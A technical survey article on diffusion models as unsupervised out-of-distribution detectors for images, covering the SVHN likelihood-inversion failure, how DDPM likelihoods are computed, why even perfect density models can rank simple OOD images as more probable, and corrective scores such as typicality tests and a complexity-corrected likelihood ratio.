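# Diffusion models as out-of-distribution detectors

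## Image likelihoods, the SVHN failure and how diffusion models work

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input comes from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles will still label a picture of a house number, often with high confidence, and a detector placed in front of it can hold such pictures back. One long-standing approach uses a generative model, which learns how the training images are distributed and can estimate how probable any new image is. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, are a recent family of generative models and are now central to image generation. Older families surprised the field by failing as detectors when, after training on photographs of objects, they rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs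 of objects.

### Detection without labels

Many detectors rely on a classifier, which needs labelled training data. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that labels can be expensive or impossible to get, for instance in the microscopy of tissue samples. Another option is to train a classifier to tell normal inputs from anomalous ones, but this requires examples of the anomalies in advance. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, call that a severe flaw when anomalies are rare or produced by an adversary.

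Unsupervised detection needs neither labels nor examples of anomalies. The builder fits a density model to a set of in-distribution images and uses it to give each new input a single number, its detection score. Inputs whose score falls beyond a threshold count as OOD. The builder can set the threshold from in-distribution images alone, for example so that it rejects 5% of them. The obvious score is the likelihood, the probability density that the model gives the input, or its negative logarithm (the negative log-likelihood, NLL), which is high for improbable inputs. A test of "A against B" treats dataset A as in-distribution and dataset B as OOD, and the detector may use only knowledge of A.

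Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution images get the scores 2, 3 and 5, where higher means more unusual, and two OOD images get 4 and 6. The OOD image has the higher score in five of the six pairs (4 exceeds 2 and 3 but not 5, and 6 exceeds all three), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector reaches 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A value near 0 is called an inversion, because the scores separate the two groups almost perfectly but rank the OOD inputs as less unusual than the in-distribution ones.

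Six datasets of small images recur in these tests. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, such as dogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same format but a hundred classes of everyday things, so CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is a near-OOD test, meaning that the two datasets have similar content. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains 32 × 32 colour images of digits cropped from photographs of buildings. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, often shrunk to the same size. MNIST contains handwritten digits and FashionMNIST contains thumbnails of clothing, both in grey at 28 × 28. A CIFAR-sized image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels times three colours), and an MNIST-sized image is a list of 784.

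### The SVHN failure

Two kinds of generative model seemed well suited to out-of-distribution detection because both compute an exact likelihood. A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that maps an image x to a point z of the same dimension with a simple density, usually Gaussian. Its log-likelihood is log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, where the second term corrects for how much f stretches space around x. An autoregressive model puts the pixel values in a fixed order, predicts a probability distribution for each value from those before it, and multiplies the probabilities of the actual values to get the image's likelihood.

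In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on several datasets and measured the likelihood of test images from other datasets. They report bits per dimension, which is the NLL in bits divided by the number of values in the image, so lower means more likely. This can also be read as the average number of bits that a compression program built on the model would need for each pixel value.

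| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (test) | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | uniform grey | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | random pixels | 15.773 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST (test) | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

SVHN's house-number images take over one bit per dimension fewer to encode than images like those the model was trained on. Over 3,072 dimensions the gap is about 3,300 bits, a density ratio of roughly 2 to the power 3,300 in favour of SVHN. A few outliers don't explain the gap, because histograms show the whole SVHN distribution shifted toward higher likelihoods. PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses images into a latent code, gave the same result. Models trained on CelebA also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN. Models trained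 on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though the margin for the two CIFAR sets was modest.

Detection works when the datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images, and a Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST images a lower likelihood than MNIST images. The difference between the two directions may arise because house numbers seem to need few bits under any of these models. In the table, a Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for house numbers. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needs a third of a bit more, but that is still less than it needs for CIFAR-10 images. A uniform grey square needs even fewer bits than a house number.

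Choi and colleagues independently found the same thing and measured it by AUROC. With Glow's likelihood as the detection score, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.075. Flagging the inputs with the highest likelihood instead of the lowest would raise this to 0.925, but it would make detection worse on the other datasets they tested. With the usual rule, the same model reached 0.756 against CelebA, 0.938 against a small-format ImageNet and 1.00 against random noise. Someone who knows only the in-distribution data cannot tell in advance which rule will work for a given input.

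Why does it happen? Nalisnick and colleagues first looked at the two terms of Glow's likelihood separately. The density of the mapped point was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be, and the stretching term was much higher. That made the stretching term the suspect, so they built a version of Glow in which it is the same for every input. SVHN still won. They then approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic around the average image, on the assumption (roughly true here) that the two datasets share the same mean. For a training distribution p* and another distribution q with covariances Σ_p* and Σ_q, the expected gap becomes

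E_q(log p) − E_p*(log p) ≈ ½ Tr( H (Σ_q − Σ_p*) ),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log-density. For the constant-stretch Glow the relevant entries of H are negative whatever the trained weights, so the dataset with less pixel variance wins. SVHN has less in all three colour channels: 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. In the group's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

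The paper acknowledges that the approximation is crude, and the derivation covers only constant-stretch flows. The approximation's predictions held up, though. Pulling an image's pixel values towards mid-grey shrinks the variance, and doing so raised the likelihood for both datasets. Averaging five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged, and so did stopping training at any earlier point.

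Choi and colleagues discuss a more general problem, that high density and high probability are different things in many dimensions. The density of a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions peaks at the origin, yet nearly all its samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 28 (the square root of 784). An input can therefore be suspicious because its likelihood is too high, which a threshold on low likelihood will miss. They were cautious about this explanation. When they scored images by their distance from the shell on which a Glow should place its training data, the AUROC for SVHN rose to 0.744 but the one for CelebA fell to 0.229. Their Glow also did not place CIFAR-10 on that shell. Their ensemble correction, one of several methods that repair flow likelihoods, separated SVHN perfectly although by their own argument it should have failed, and neither account is complete.

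### How a diffusion model works

All of this evidence comes from models from 2018. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) introduced the standard form of the diffusion model in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM). They built on earlier theory and were the first to show that such models could generate high-quality images.

Training starts with a fixed procedure for destroying images. At each step t, from 1 to T, it shrinks the image slightly, multiplying it by √(1 − β_t), and adds Gaussian noise of variance β_t. Ho and colleagues use T = 1000 steps and let β_t grow evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Nobody has to run the steps one at a time, because a sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian. Writing ᾱ_t for the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t, the noisy image is

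x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where x_0 is the clean image and ε is standard Gaussian noise. The index t is the noise level. With the settings above, ᾱ_t is about 0.90 at t = 100, about 0.08 at t = 500 and about 0.00004 at t = 1000, by which point practically nothing of the image is left. With a long enough schedule x_T is close to pure Gaussian noise, and this gives generation its starting point, as *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) explains.

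The denoiser is a network ε_θ(x_t, t) that receives a noisy image and its noise level and predicts the noise. One training step draws a clean image, a random noise level and a random ε, forms x_t by the formula above, and adjusts the weights to reduce

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because either can be computed from the other by rearranging the noising formula: x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the full derivation. The estimate x̂_0 preserves all but the fine detail of the original at small t, but only the large-scale layout at large t, where the network fills in the rest from what it learned in training. To generate an image, one starts from noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly from t = T down to 0. Each pass through the network is a function evaluation, and the usual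 measure of a detector's compute is the number of evaluations it needs to score one input.

### The denoiser as an estimate of the score

The noisy images at level t have a density of their own, p_t, a smoothed version of the density of the clean ones. The gradient of its logarithm with respect to the image, ∇ log p_t(x_t), is the score. It points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. (The name is unfortunate in this field: the score is a vector with as many entries as the image, while a detection score is one number.)

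A trained denoiser already contains the score, and the argument is short. If the clean image x_0 were known, x_t would follow a Gaussian around √ᾱ_t · x_0, and the gradient of its log-density would be −ε / √(1 − ᾱ_t). Averaging over all the clean images that could have led to this x_t gives Tweedie's formula:

∇ log p_t(x_t) = −E(ε | x_t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t).

The expectation on the right is the average noise given the noisy image. A network trained to minimise squared error converges to this average, so −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t) estimates the score. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the equivalence as exact for the best possible denoiser. They also warn that score estimates can be inaccurate in regions where training samples are scarce. This matters for detection because an OOD image with little noise may well lie in such a region. It is also one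 reason for training on many noise levels, since heavy noise spreads the data into the gaps.

### Two ways to a likelihood

The exact likelihood of an image under a DDPM would require a sum over every noisy path that leads to it, which is out of reach. Ho and colleagues use a computable substitute, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). With its sign reversed it is an upper bound on the NLL, with one term for each stage of the process:

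−log p(x_0) ≤ L_T + (L_{T−1} + … + L_1) + L_0.

L_T compares the fully noised image with pure noise and is negligible. L_0 is the cost of the exact pixel values at the very end. Each term between them compares two Gaussians: the true distribution of the slightly less noisy image, which has a simple formula once x_0 is known, and the model's guess at it. Their distance reduces to the distance between their means, and that in turn to a denoising error. Apart from a constant,

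L_{t−1} = w_t · E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², with w_t = β_t² / (2 v_t (1 − β_t)(1 − ᾱ_t)),

where v_t is the variance that the model uses in its own denoising step. The ELBO is thus a weighted sum of denoising errors over the noise levels.

The weights are very uneven. For v_t = β_t, one of the two choices the group tried, w_t is about 0.27 at t = 2, falls to about 0.01 by t = 100, and stays near or below that through t = 1000. An error in removing almost invisible noise therefore counts far more than an equal error in reconstructing the layout of the picture. The loss given earlier sets every weight to 1. On CIFAR-10 this produced much better pictures, with an FID (a distance between generated and real images, lower being better) of 3.17 instead of 13.51, but made the bound slightly worse, at 3.75 bits per dimension instead of 3.70.

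Both figures are poor for a density model. The same paper's table lists 3.03 for Gated PixelCNN, a model from the family that had failed on SVHN, so DDPM made better pictures without being a better density model. Ho and colleagues found that the last term, L_0, accounts for 1.97 of the 3.75 bits, and that these bits describe deviations of about 0.95 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. More than half of the likelihood therefore concerns detail that no viewer would notice. This is a bad sign for a detector, because the information that distinguishes a horse from a house number is in the remaining bits.

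There is also a way to a likelihood that does without the bound. If the noising steps become ever smaller and more numerous, the process turns into a stochastic differential equation, dx = −½ β(t) x dt + √β(t) dw, in which dw stands for an infinitesimal dose of Gaussian noise. Lai and colleagues show how DDPM and an earlier score-based model both arise as discrete versions of one such equation. It has a deterministic twin, the probability-flow ODE (ordinary differential equation):

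dx/dt = −½ β(t) ( x + ∇ log p_t(x) ).

An individual image moves differently under the two equations, but at every time t the distribution of images has the same density p_t under both. The only unknown on the right-hand side of the deterministic equation is the score, which the denoiser provides. Solving this equation from t = 0 to T turns an image into a point that should look like Gaussian noise, and solving it backwards recovers the image.

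A deterministic, reversible map from images to Gaussian noise is a normalizing flow, here one with continuous depth instead of a stack of layers. Its likelihood has the same two ingredients as Glow's. Writing f_θ for the right-hand side of the ODE with the learned score put in,

log p_0(x(0)) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫ ∇·f_θ(x(t), t) dt, from 0 to T.

The first term is the Gaussian density at the end point. The integral adds up the divergence of f_θ, the rate at which the flow expands space around the image as it moves. For an image of 3,072 values, the exact divergence would take thousands of derivative computations at every moment, so in practice Hutchinson's estimator replaces it with vᵀJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives and v is a random vector. This equals the divergence on average. Ding and colleagues stress that the ODE gives the likelihood itself to high accuracy, whereas the ELBO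 of a DDPM or a VAE is only a bound. The remaining error comes from the numerical solver, the random estimate and, above all, the learned score.

The ODE makes it possible to compute a diffusion model's likelihoods and run the same test that Glow failed, which helps distinguish between the rival explanations. If Glow and PixelCNN ranked SVHN too high because they modeled photographs poorly, a model that fits photographs better should narrow or close the gap. If the cause is that the images have low variance and detail that takes few bits to encode, a better fit may change very little. An early result using the ELBO is discouraging. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) measured an AUROC of only 0.091 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*.

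## A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN the higher likelihood

The AUROC of 0.091 comes from the ELBO, which only bounds the likelihood, so it doesn't by itself show whether the model or the bound causes the failure. Heng and colleagues took a published CIFAR-10 checkpoint of Improved DDPM, a refinement of the original DDPM, and ran its standard evaluation code, which takes 1,000 function evaluations per image. They used the resulting bound as the detection score. In about ten of every eleven random pairs, the SVHN image gets a higher bound than the CIFAR-10 image. A model trained on CelebA does almost as badly against SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.105, but a model trained on SVHN reaches 0.990 against CIFAR-10.

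Choi and colleagues found nearly the same pattern for Glow, whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.075, although diffusion models fit photographs much better. A comparison in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025) lists 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 for Glow and 2.94 for Improved DDPM. The difference is about 1,260 bits per image, yet the AUROC is nearly the same. Heng's checkpoint may not be the exact version that scored 2.94, but a poor fit to photographs now looks like a weak explanation for the failure.

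### The ODE likelihood and a conflicting set of results

The ELBO understates the likelihood by an amount that varies from image to image, so in principle this gap alone could rank two datasets in the wrong order. The probability-flow ODE has no such gap. Ding and colleagues trained a score-based diffusion model on CIFAR-10 images and plotted its NLLs for both datasets, and SVHN's were again lower. They give no AUROC for this test. They describe only the ODE for computing likelihoods, and they describe it for learned features, but the pixel test presumably used it too. If so, the ELBO's gap can't explain the result. Ding and colleagues attribute the result to pixel space itself. Two images with different content can be close together in pixel space, while shifting an image sideways can move it a long way, so a density over pixels mostly captures colour, luminance and texture. The same kind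 of likelihood, computed on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier, separates the two datasets much better.

The more recent *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proposes a detector and lists the diffusion NLL as a baseline, with an AUROC of 0.545 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and only 0.635 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. These results differ from the earlier ones on how poorly the raw likelihood performs, and the table shows both sets. Textures is a collection of photographs of surfaces and materials.

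| In-distribution | OOD | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.091 | 0.545 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.574 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.558 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.609 | – |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.635 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.636 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.992 | 0.660 |
| SVHN | Textures | 0.983 | – |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.507 |
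| CelebA | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.753 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.786 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | Textures | 0.809 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | – | 0.480 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | – | 0.481 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | – | 0.484 |

On the nine pairs that both groups report, the average AUROCs are close (0.652 and 0.618), but the individual results follow very different patterns. Heng's AUROCs depend almost entirely on how SVHN is used: they are near 1 when it is the training set, near 0.1 when it is the OOD set, and between 0.52 and 0.81 when it is absent. Javid's all lie between 0.48 and 0.75. Javid and colleagues test on 500 images from each dataset, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02, and chance cannot explain a difference of 0.45.

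The two groups may not have measured the same thing. Where they describe their baselines, Javid and colleagues don't specify whether their NLL is an ELBO or an ODE likelihood, or whether they ran this baseline themselves. They say they follow the protocol of an earlier detector, EigenScore, wherever possible. Their own 32 × 32 denoisers use EDM, a training recipe tuned for image quality, and such recipes can make likelihoods much worse. When Li and colleagues switched one of their models to the EDM architecture and weighting, the images improved but the NLL on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.35 to 10.31 bits per dimension. An NLL with that much error could push every AUROC towards 0.5. This is a guess, since nothing confirms that the baseline used those denoisers.

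Heng's figures are better documented and agree with the results of flows and autoregressive models on the same pairs, so they deserve more weight. On either set of figures, the raw likelihood of a CIFAR-10 model is too weak to use as a detector, with a best result of 0.609, on Textures. The denoising errors behind the likelihood can do better, as a summed diffusion loss reached 0.941 in one experiment.

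### Why even a perfect model can prefer the wrong images

It is tempting to conclude that the models have learned the wrong density. But a model with exactly the right density can also invert, and it takes two lines to show it. Let p be the in-distribution density, q the density of the OOD data, and suppose the model equals p. The average NLL of the OOD data splits into two parts:

E_q(−log p) = E_q(−log q) + E_q(log q/p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

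H(q) is the entropy of q, the average cost of encoding OOD data with their own ideal model. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra cost of encoding them with p instead. It is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are the same. For in-distribution data there is no extra cost, so their average NLL is H(p). Subtracting gives

E_q(−log p) − E_p(−log p) = H(q) − H(p) + KL(q‖p).

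A detector that flags high NLLs needs the right-hand side to be positive. The divergence is never negative, but the entropy gap can have either sign. If the OOD data are so simple that H(p) exceeds H(q) by more than the divergence, they get the lower NLL on average, even from a perfect model.

Two Gaussians in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-sized image make this concrete. Let p = N(0, I) and q = N(0, 0.25 I), so that the OOD data have the same centre and half the spread. Then

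- H(q) − H(p) = (3072/2) · ln 0.25 ≈ −2,129 nats,
- KL(q‖p) = (3072/2) · (0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) ≈ 977 nats,

and the net difference is −1,152 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 0.54 bits per dimension in favour of the OOD data. The overlap between the two groups is negligible. Under p, an input's NLL is a constant plus half its squared length, and for in-distribution samples this varies with a standard deviation of only 39 nats. A gap of 1,152 nats therefore means an AUROC of essentially zero, from a model without any error.

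Training on q and testing on p reverses the sign of the entropy gap. Both terms are now positive, 2,129 and 2,479 nats, so the average negative log-likelihood is 4,608 nats higher on the OOD data. Adding the gaps for the two directions cancels the entropies and leaves the two divergences, which can't be negative. Perfect models of two datasets therefore can't both give the other dataset the higher likelihood on average. In Heng's results, at most one direction of any pair inverts, and SVHN is always the OOD set when it does.

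The 2018 Glow results allow a rough version of the same calculation for real images. If each dataset's entropy is estimated by its code length under a Glow trained on that dataset, SVHN's entropy is 1.41 bits per dimension lower than CIFAR-10's. The penalty for encoding SVHN with the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 was only 0.33 bits per dimension. It would have had to be more than four times as large for that model to give the two datasets equal likelihood.

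The identity shows that a perfect model can invert, but not that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would invert on SVHN. The true density of animal and vehicle photographs might give house numbers almost no probability, in which case the divergence would be enormous and the inversion would disappear. The 0.33 bits describe Glow's density, and no training image shows how low a model's density should be at a house number. The identity means that better density estimation is not guaranteed to fix the problem, but the observed failure could still be partly an estimation error.

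Javid and colleagues prove a version of this identity for denoising errors and check it on trained diffusion models. They show that, at a given noise level, an ideal in-distribution denoiser's mean squared error on OOD images minus its error on in-distribution images equals a "denoisability gap" plus a mismatch term. The denoisability gap is the error of an ideal OOD denoiser on OOD images minus the error of the ideal in-distribution denoiser on in-distribution images. The mismatch term is the mean squared distance between the two denoisers' outputs on noisy OOD images, so it cannot be negative. Integrated over all signal-to-noise ratios and multiplied by one half, the two terms exactly equal the entropy gap and the KL divergence, respectively.

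In the Gaussian example, when the noise has the same variance as the in-distribution data, the ideal in-distribution denoiser makes an error of 0.5 per pixel value on in-distribution data. On OOD data, an ideal OOD denoiser makes an error of 0.2, and using the in-distribution denoiser instead adds 0.1125. The in-distribution denoiser's error on OOD data is therefore 0.3125, so although it was not built for OOD data, it restores them better than in-distribution data.

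To measure this on images, the group used denoisers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN to approximate the ideal ones. With SVHN as the OOD set, the denoisability gap was negative for both CIFAR datasets, and the mismatch term offset only 18% to 51% of it. The sum of the two estimated terms came within 1.3% of the observed gap at low noise and within 8.3% at every noise level. The inversion in these networks therefore comes from the simplicity of house numbers, which makes them so much easier to denoise that the extra error from using a denoiser trained on CIFAR doesn't cancel the advantage.

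This measurement also makes the group's AUROC of 0.545 for the likelihood harder to accept. The negative ELBO is mostly a positively weighted sum of such errors. If SVHN images have the lower error on average across the noise levels, an ELBO computed from the same denoisers should also be higher for them.

### High density in a region of tiny volume

The entropy identity describes averages over whole datasets. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a single region can have a high density even though the model never generates anything from it. The probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density, and in many dimensions the volume can be small enough to cancel almost any density. This happens most easily when the density is concentrated around a low-dimensional surface. An image of a digit on a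 plain wall can vary in overall colour, shading and the shape of the digit, but in few other ways, whereas photographs of dogs in grass can vary in thousands of ways.

Suppose a model's density has a main Gaussian component and a second one, far away, with weight 2^−1,000, so small that nobody will ever draw a sample from it. The second component has the same spread as the first in 1,000 dimensions and half the spread in the remaining 2,072. Halving the spread in one dimension doubles the density at the centre, so the second component's peak density is 2^2,072 · 2^−1,000 = 2^1,072 times that of the first. An image at the centre of the second component would therefore get a far higher likelihood than any sample the model generates. This shows how a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 can rate house numbers highly and yet not generate them.

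Kamkari and colleagues propose a remedy suggested by this account, which is to estimate the local intrinsic dimension around the input. This is roughly the number of directions in which the input can move without leaving the region of high density. An input with a high likelihood and a low local dimension is suspicious because it probably lies in a region of negligible probability. An input with a low likelihood is also suspicious, as in ordinary likelihood-based detection.

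An inversion can also occur without low dimension. In the example with two Gaussians, the OOD data fill all 3,072 dimensions, but the model still gives them the higher likelihood because their volume shrinks equally in every direction. The local dimension of a real image also depends on the scale of measurement, since sensor noise and compression make any photograph vary slightly in every pixel. The remedy needs OOD data that are simpler than the in-distribution data. Photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 should be about equally complex, so local dimension does little to help tell them apart.

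### Density rankings depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) make a more basic objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. A density is probability per unit of volume, and the unit of volume depends on how we describe the data. An invertible map f to a new description divides the density by |det ∂f/∂x|, the same stretching factor that appears in a flow's likelihood. The map loses no information, but it can change which of any two points has the higher density. In one dimension, replacing each value with its percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1, makes the density 1 everywhere. A further map can make the originally rarest values the densest. The data and the perfect model are the same in every description, so low density alone cannot define an anomaly.

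The effect is large for images. If we store the logarithm of each pixel's brightness instead of the brightness itself, an image's log-density changes by the sum of the logarithms of its pixel values. Take two uniform grey images of 3,072 values, one at half of full brightness and the other at a quarter. The change of scale lowers the darker image's log-density by 3,072 · ln 2 ≈ 2,129 nats relative to the brighter one's, which is more than the gap in the Gaussian example. The way a camera or file format encodes brightness is a convention.

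For continuous data, a change of coordinates multiplies p and q by the same factor. This factor cancels in the ratio q/p, so the KL divergence in the identity above, which helps detection, stays the same. The entropies do change, so the term that causes inversions depends on the choice of coordinates.

The argument about coordinates has two limits. Everyone who runs the SVHN test uses the same pixel values, so the freedom to choose coordinates cannot explain why SVHN gets the higher likelihood with those values. The argument also applies only to densities, whereas a stored image consists of whole numbers from 0 to 255. DDPM's last ELBO term assigns probabilities to these discrete values, so the whole ELBO bounds the probability of one exact image. Reversible re-encoding doesn't change that probability. The entropy identity holds for discrete probabilities in the same form, and SVHN images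 still need fewer bits than CIFAR-10 images after any such re-encoding. To avoid the inversion, a detector has to discard some information, as a feature encoder does, or use something besides the likelihood.

### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

The cheapest change is to keep the likelihood and drop the assumption that only low values are suspicious. A typicality test measures how far an input's NLL lies from the average NLL of in-distribution data, in either direction:

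detection score = | −log p(x) − H(p) |.

This works perfectly in the Gaussian example, where in-distribution NLLs stay within about 100 nats of their average and OOD NLLs are 1,152 nats below it.

Li and colleagues apply the test to a cascaded diffusion model that they built for good likelihoods. It first models a coarse version of the image, then the finer detail given the coarse version. A cascade normally has no usable likelihood, because the coarse image is an extra variable and computing the likelihood would require summing over all its possible values. Li and colleagues avoid this with a change of coordinates that preserves volume, so the stretching factor is 1. One version uses the Haar wavelet transform, which replaces each 2 × 2 block of pixels with a scaled average and three differences. This turns a CIFAR-10 image into 768 coarse values and 2,304 detail values, still 3,072 in total.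 The image's log-likelihood is then the log-likelihood of the coarse values plus that of the details given the coarse values, with no correction. A second version uses a Laplacian pyramid, which stores the coarse image and the difference between the original and an enlarged copy of the coarse image.

Both versions fit CIFAR-10 better than the other models Li and colleagues list, at 2.35 bits per dimension for wavelets and 2.36 for the pyramid. The previous best diffusion model, the variational diffusion model (VDM), has 2.49. For detection, they compute the score from the ELBO, one image at a time, and estimate the sum over noise levels from 20 random draws. Against SVHN, the wavelet model reaches an AUROC of 0.74 and the pyramid model 0.71, compared with 0.53 for VDM, 0.24 for Glow and 0.32 for PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. On constant images, Glow and PixelCNN++ score 0.0 and both cascades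 score 1.0, as a test for excessively high likelihoods should. Both cascades also detect uniform random noise perfectly, but so does Glow.

An AUROC of 0.74 is far better than an inverted ranking, but still too low for a detector that has to reject house numbers. It is also hard to tell where the improvement comes from, because the table takes its figures for existing models from the literature, which may not use the same test, and gives no result for the cascades with the ordinary one-sided rule. SVHN is the only real image dataset among the OOD sets. Results against CelebA or CIFAR-100 would better show whether the test works without knowing the direction of the error in advance.

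A rough estimate of the two-sided test's AUROC assumes that the NLLs of both datasets follow bell curves of equal width. The AUROC is then a² + (1 − a)², where a is the AUROC of the ordinary rule. Heng's 0.091 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN would become 0.83. Reversing the ordinary rule would give 0.909, but that requires knowing that the likelihood is inverted. The 0.990 for SVHN against CIFAR-10 would fall only to 0.98. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the raw likelihood gives 0.521, the formula gives 0.50. The two datasets have almost the same range of NLLs, so a test based only on the NLL cannot separate them in either direction.

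## Loss at each noise level: the complexity-corrected likelihood ratio

A likelihood sums the denoising errors from every noise level, so it doesn't show where they occur. An OOD image can be easy to denoise under faint noise and hard under strong noise, and the two effects may cancel in the sum. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, plot the errors at each noise level and build a detector from the difference between those at low and high noise. In their experiments, the summed loss had an AUROC of 0.941 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which is hard to reconcile with their plots.

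### Loss curves for simple and complex images

Goodier and Campbell trained DDPMs with 1,000 noise levels on 32 × 32 images and plotted the average error in the predicted noise against t/T. They used two pairs of datasets and trained a model on each dataset. A model trained on the simpler dataset of a pair has a higher loss on the other dataset, as a detector needs. This holds for a model trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, and for one trained on MNIST and tested on FashionMNIST.

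The results differ when the model is trained on the more complex dataset. With a model trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST has lower loss than FashionMNIST at low noise but higher loss at higher noise. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN has lower loss than CIFAR-10 at every noise level, though by a smaller margin than when the model is trained on SVHN.

Goodier and Campbell attribute this to image complexity. Faint noise is easy to spot on a plain background, so a network trained only on clothing can still remove it from a handwritten digit. On a knitted pullover, the noise mixes with real texture, and the network makes larger errors even though it was trained on such images. Strong noise hides the texture, so the network has to guess the shape, which it can do for a pullover but does badly for a 7. Under strong noise, a CIFAR-10 model apparently doesn't make larger errors on house numbers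 than on CIFAR-10 images.

### One network as both model and background model

Some corrections for older generative models subtract the part of the likelihood that reflects only the input's complexity. One method trains a second, "background" model on randomly perturbed images and takes the ratio of the two likelihoods. *Input Complexity and Out-of-distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) replaces the second model with an estimate of the input's complexity. Goodier and Campbell propose using a diffusion model's own errors at low noise as the background model.

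Let M_k be the weighted average loss over the noise levels up to a threshold k:

M_k = (1/k) · Σ λ(t) · ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε‖₁, summed over t ≤ k, with λ(t) = 0.5 + t/T.

The subscript 1 means that the loss adds up absolute differences (an L1 loss) instead of squared ones. Goodier and Campbell also train with it, citing evidence that it makes diffusion models less varied and less prone to hallucinate, which they want in a detector. The weight λ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and so plays down the low noise levels. The complexity-corrected likelihood ratio (CCLR) is

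CCLR = M_k − M_T.

Both terms are losses, so −M_T stands in for the log-likelihood of the image and −M_k for its log-likelihood under the background model. Their difference is a log-likelihood ratio, and a low value indicates that the input is OOD.

Suppose a pullover has an average loss of 0.30 in the lower half of the noise levels and 0.10 in the upper half, and a digit has 0.20 and 0.15. The total loss is then 0.20 for the pullover and 0.175 for the digit, so the digit looks more normal. With k at half of T, the CCLR is 0.10 for the pullover and 0.025 for the digit, which ranks them correctly. In general, if R_k is the weighted average loss over the levels above k, then M_T = (k/T) · M_k + (1 − k/T) · R_k, and therefore

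CCLR = (1 − k/T) · (M_k − R_k).

Up to a constant factor, the detector compares the loss at low noise with the loss at high noise. It flags an image if the low-noise loss is small, the high-noise loss is large, or both.

To score one image, the algorithm makes 100 copies of it, adds noise to them at 100 evenly spaced levels between 0 and T, and runs them through the denoiser as a single batch. The weighted mean of the errors gives M_T. Only a fraction k/T of those levels lie below the threshold, so the algorithm repeats the whole batch T/k times, combines the repeats and keeps the levels below k. This bases M_k on as many samples as M_T. It takes 300 function evaluations per image for k/T = 1/2 and 2,100 for k/T = 1/20. Most of the extra evaluations are unnecessary, because 100 copies spaced between 0 and k would serve the same purpose for any threshold. The pseudocode also combines the repeats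 with a log-sum-exp where the formula has a mean. If the losses are averages over pixels, this adds little more than a constant and does not change the ranking of images.

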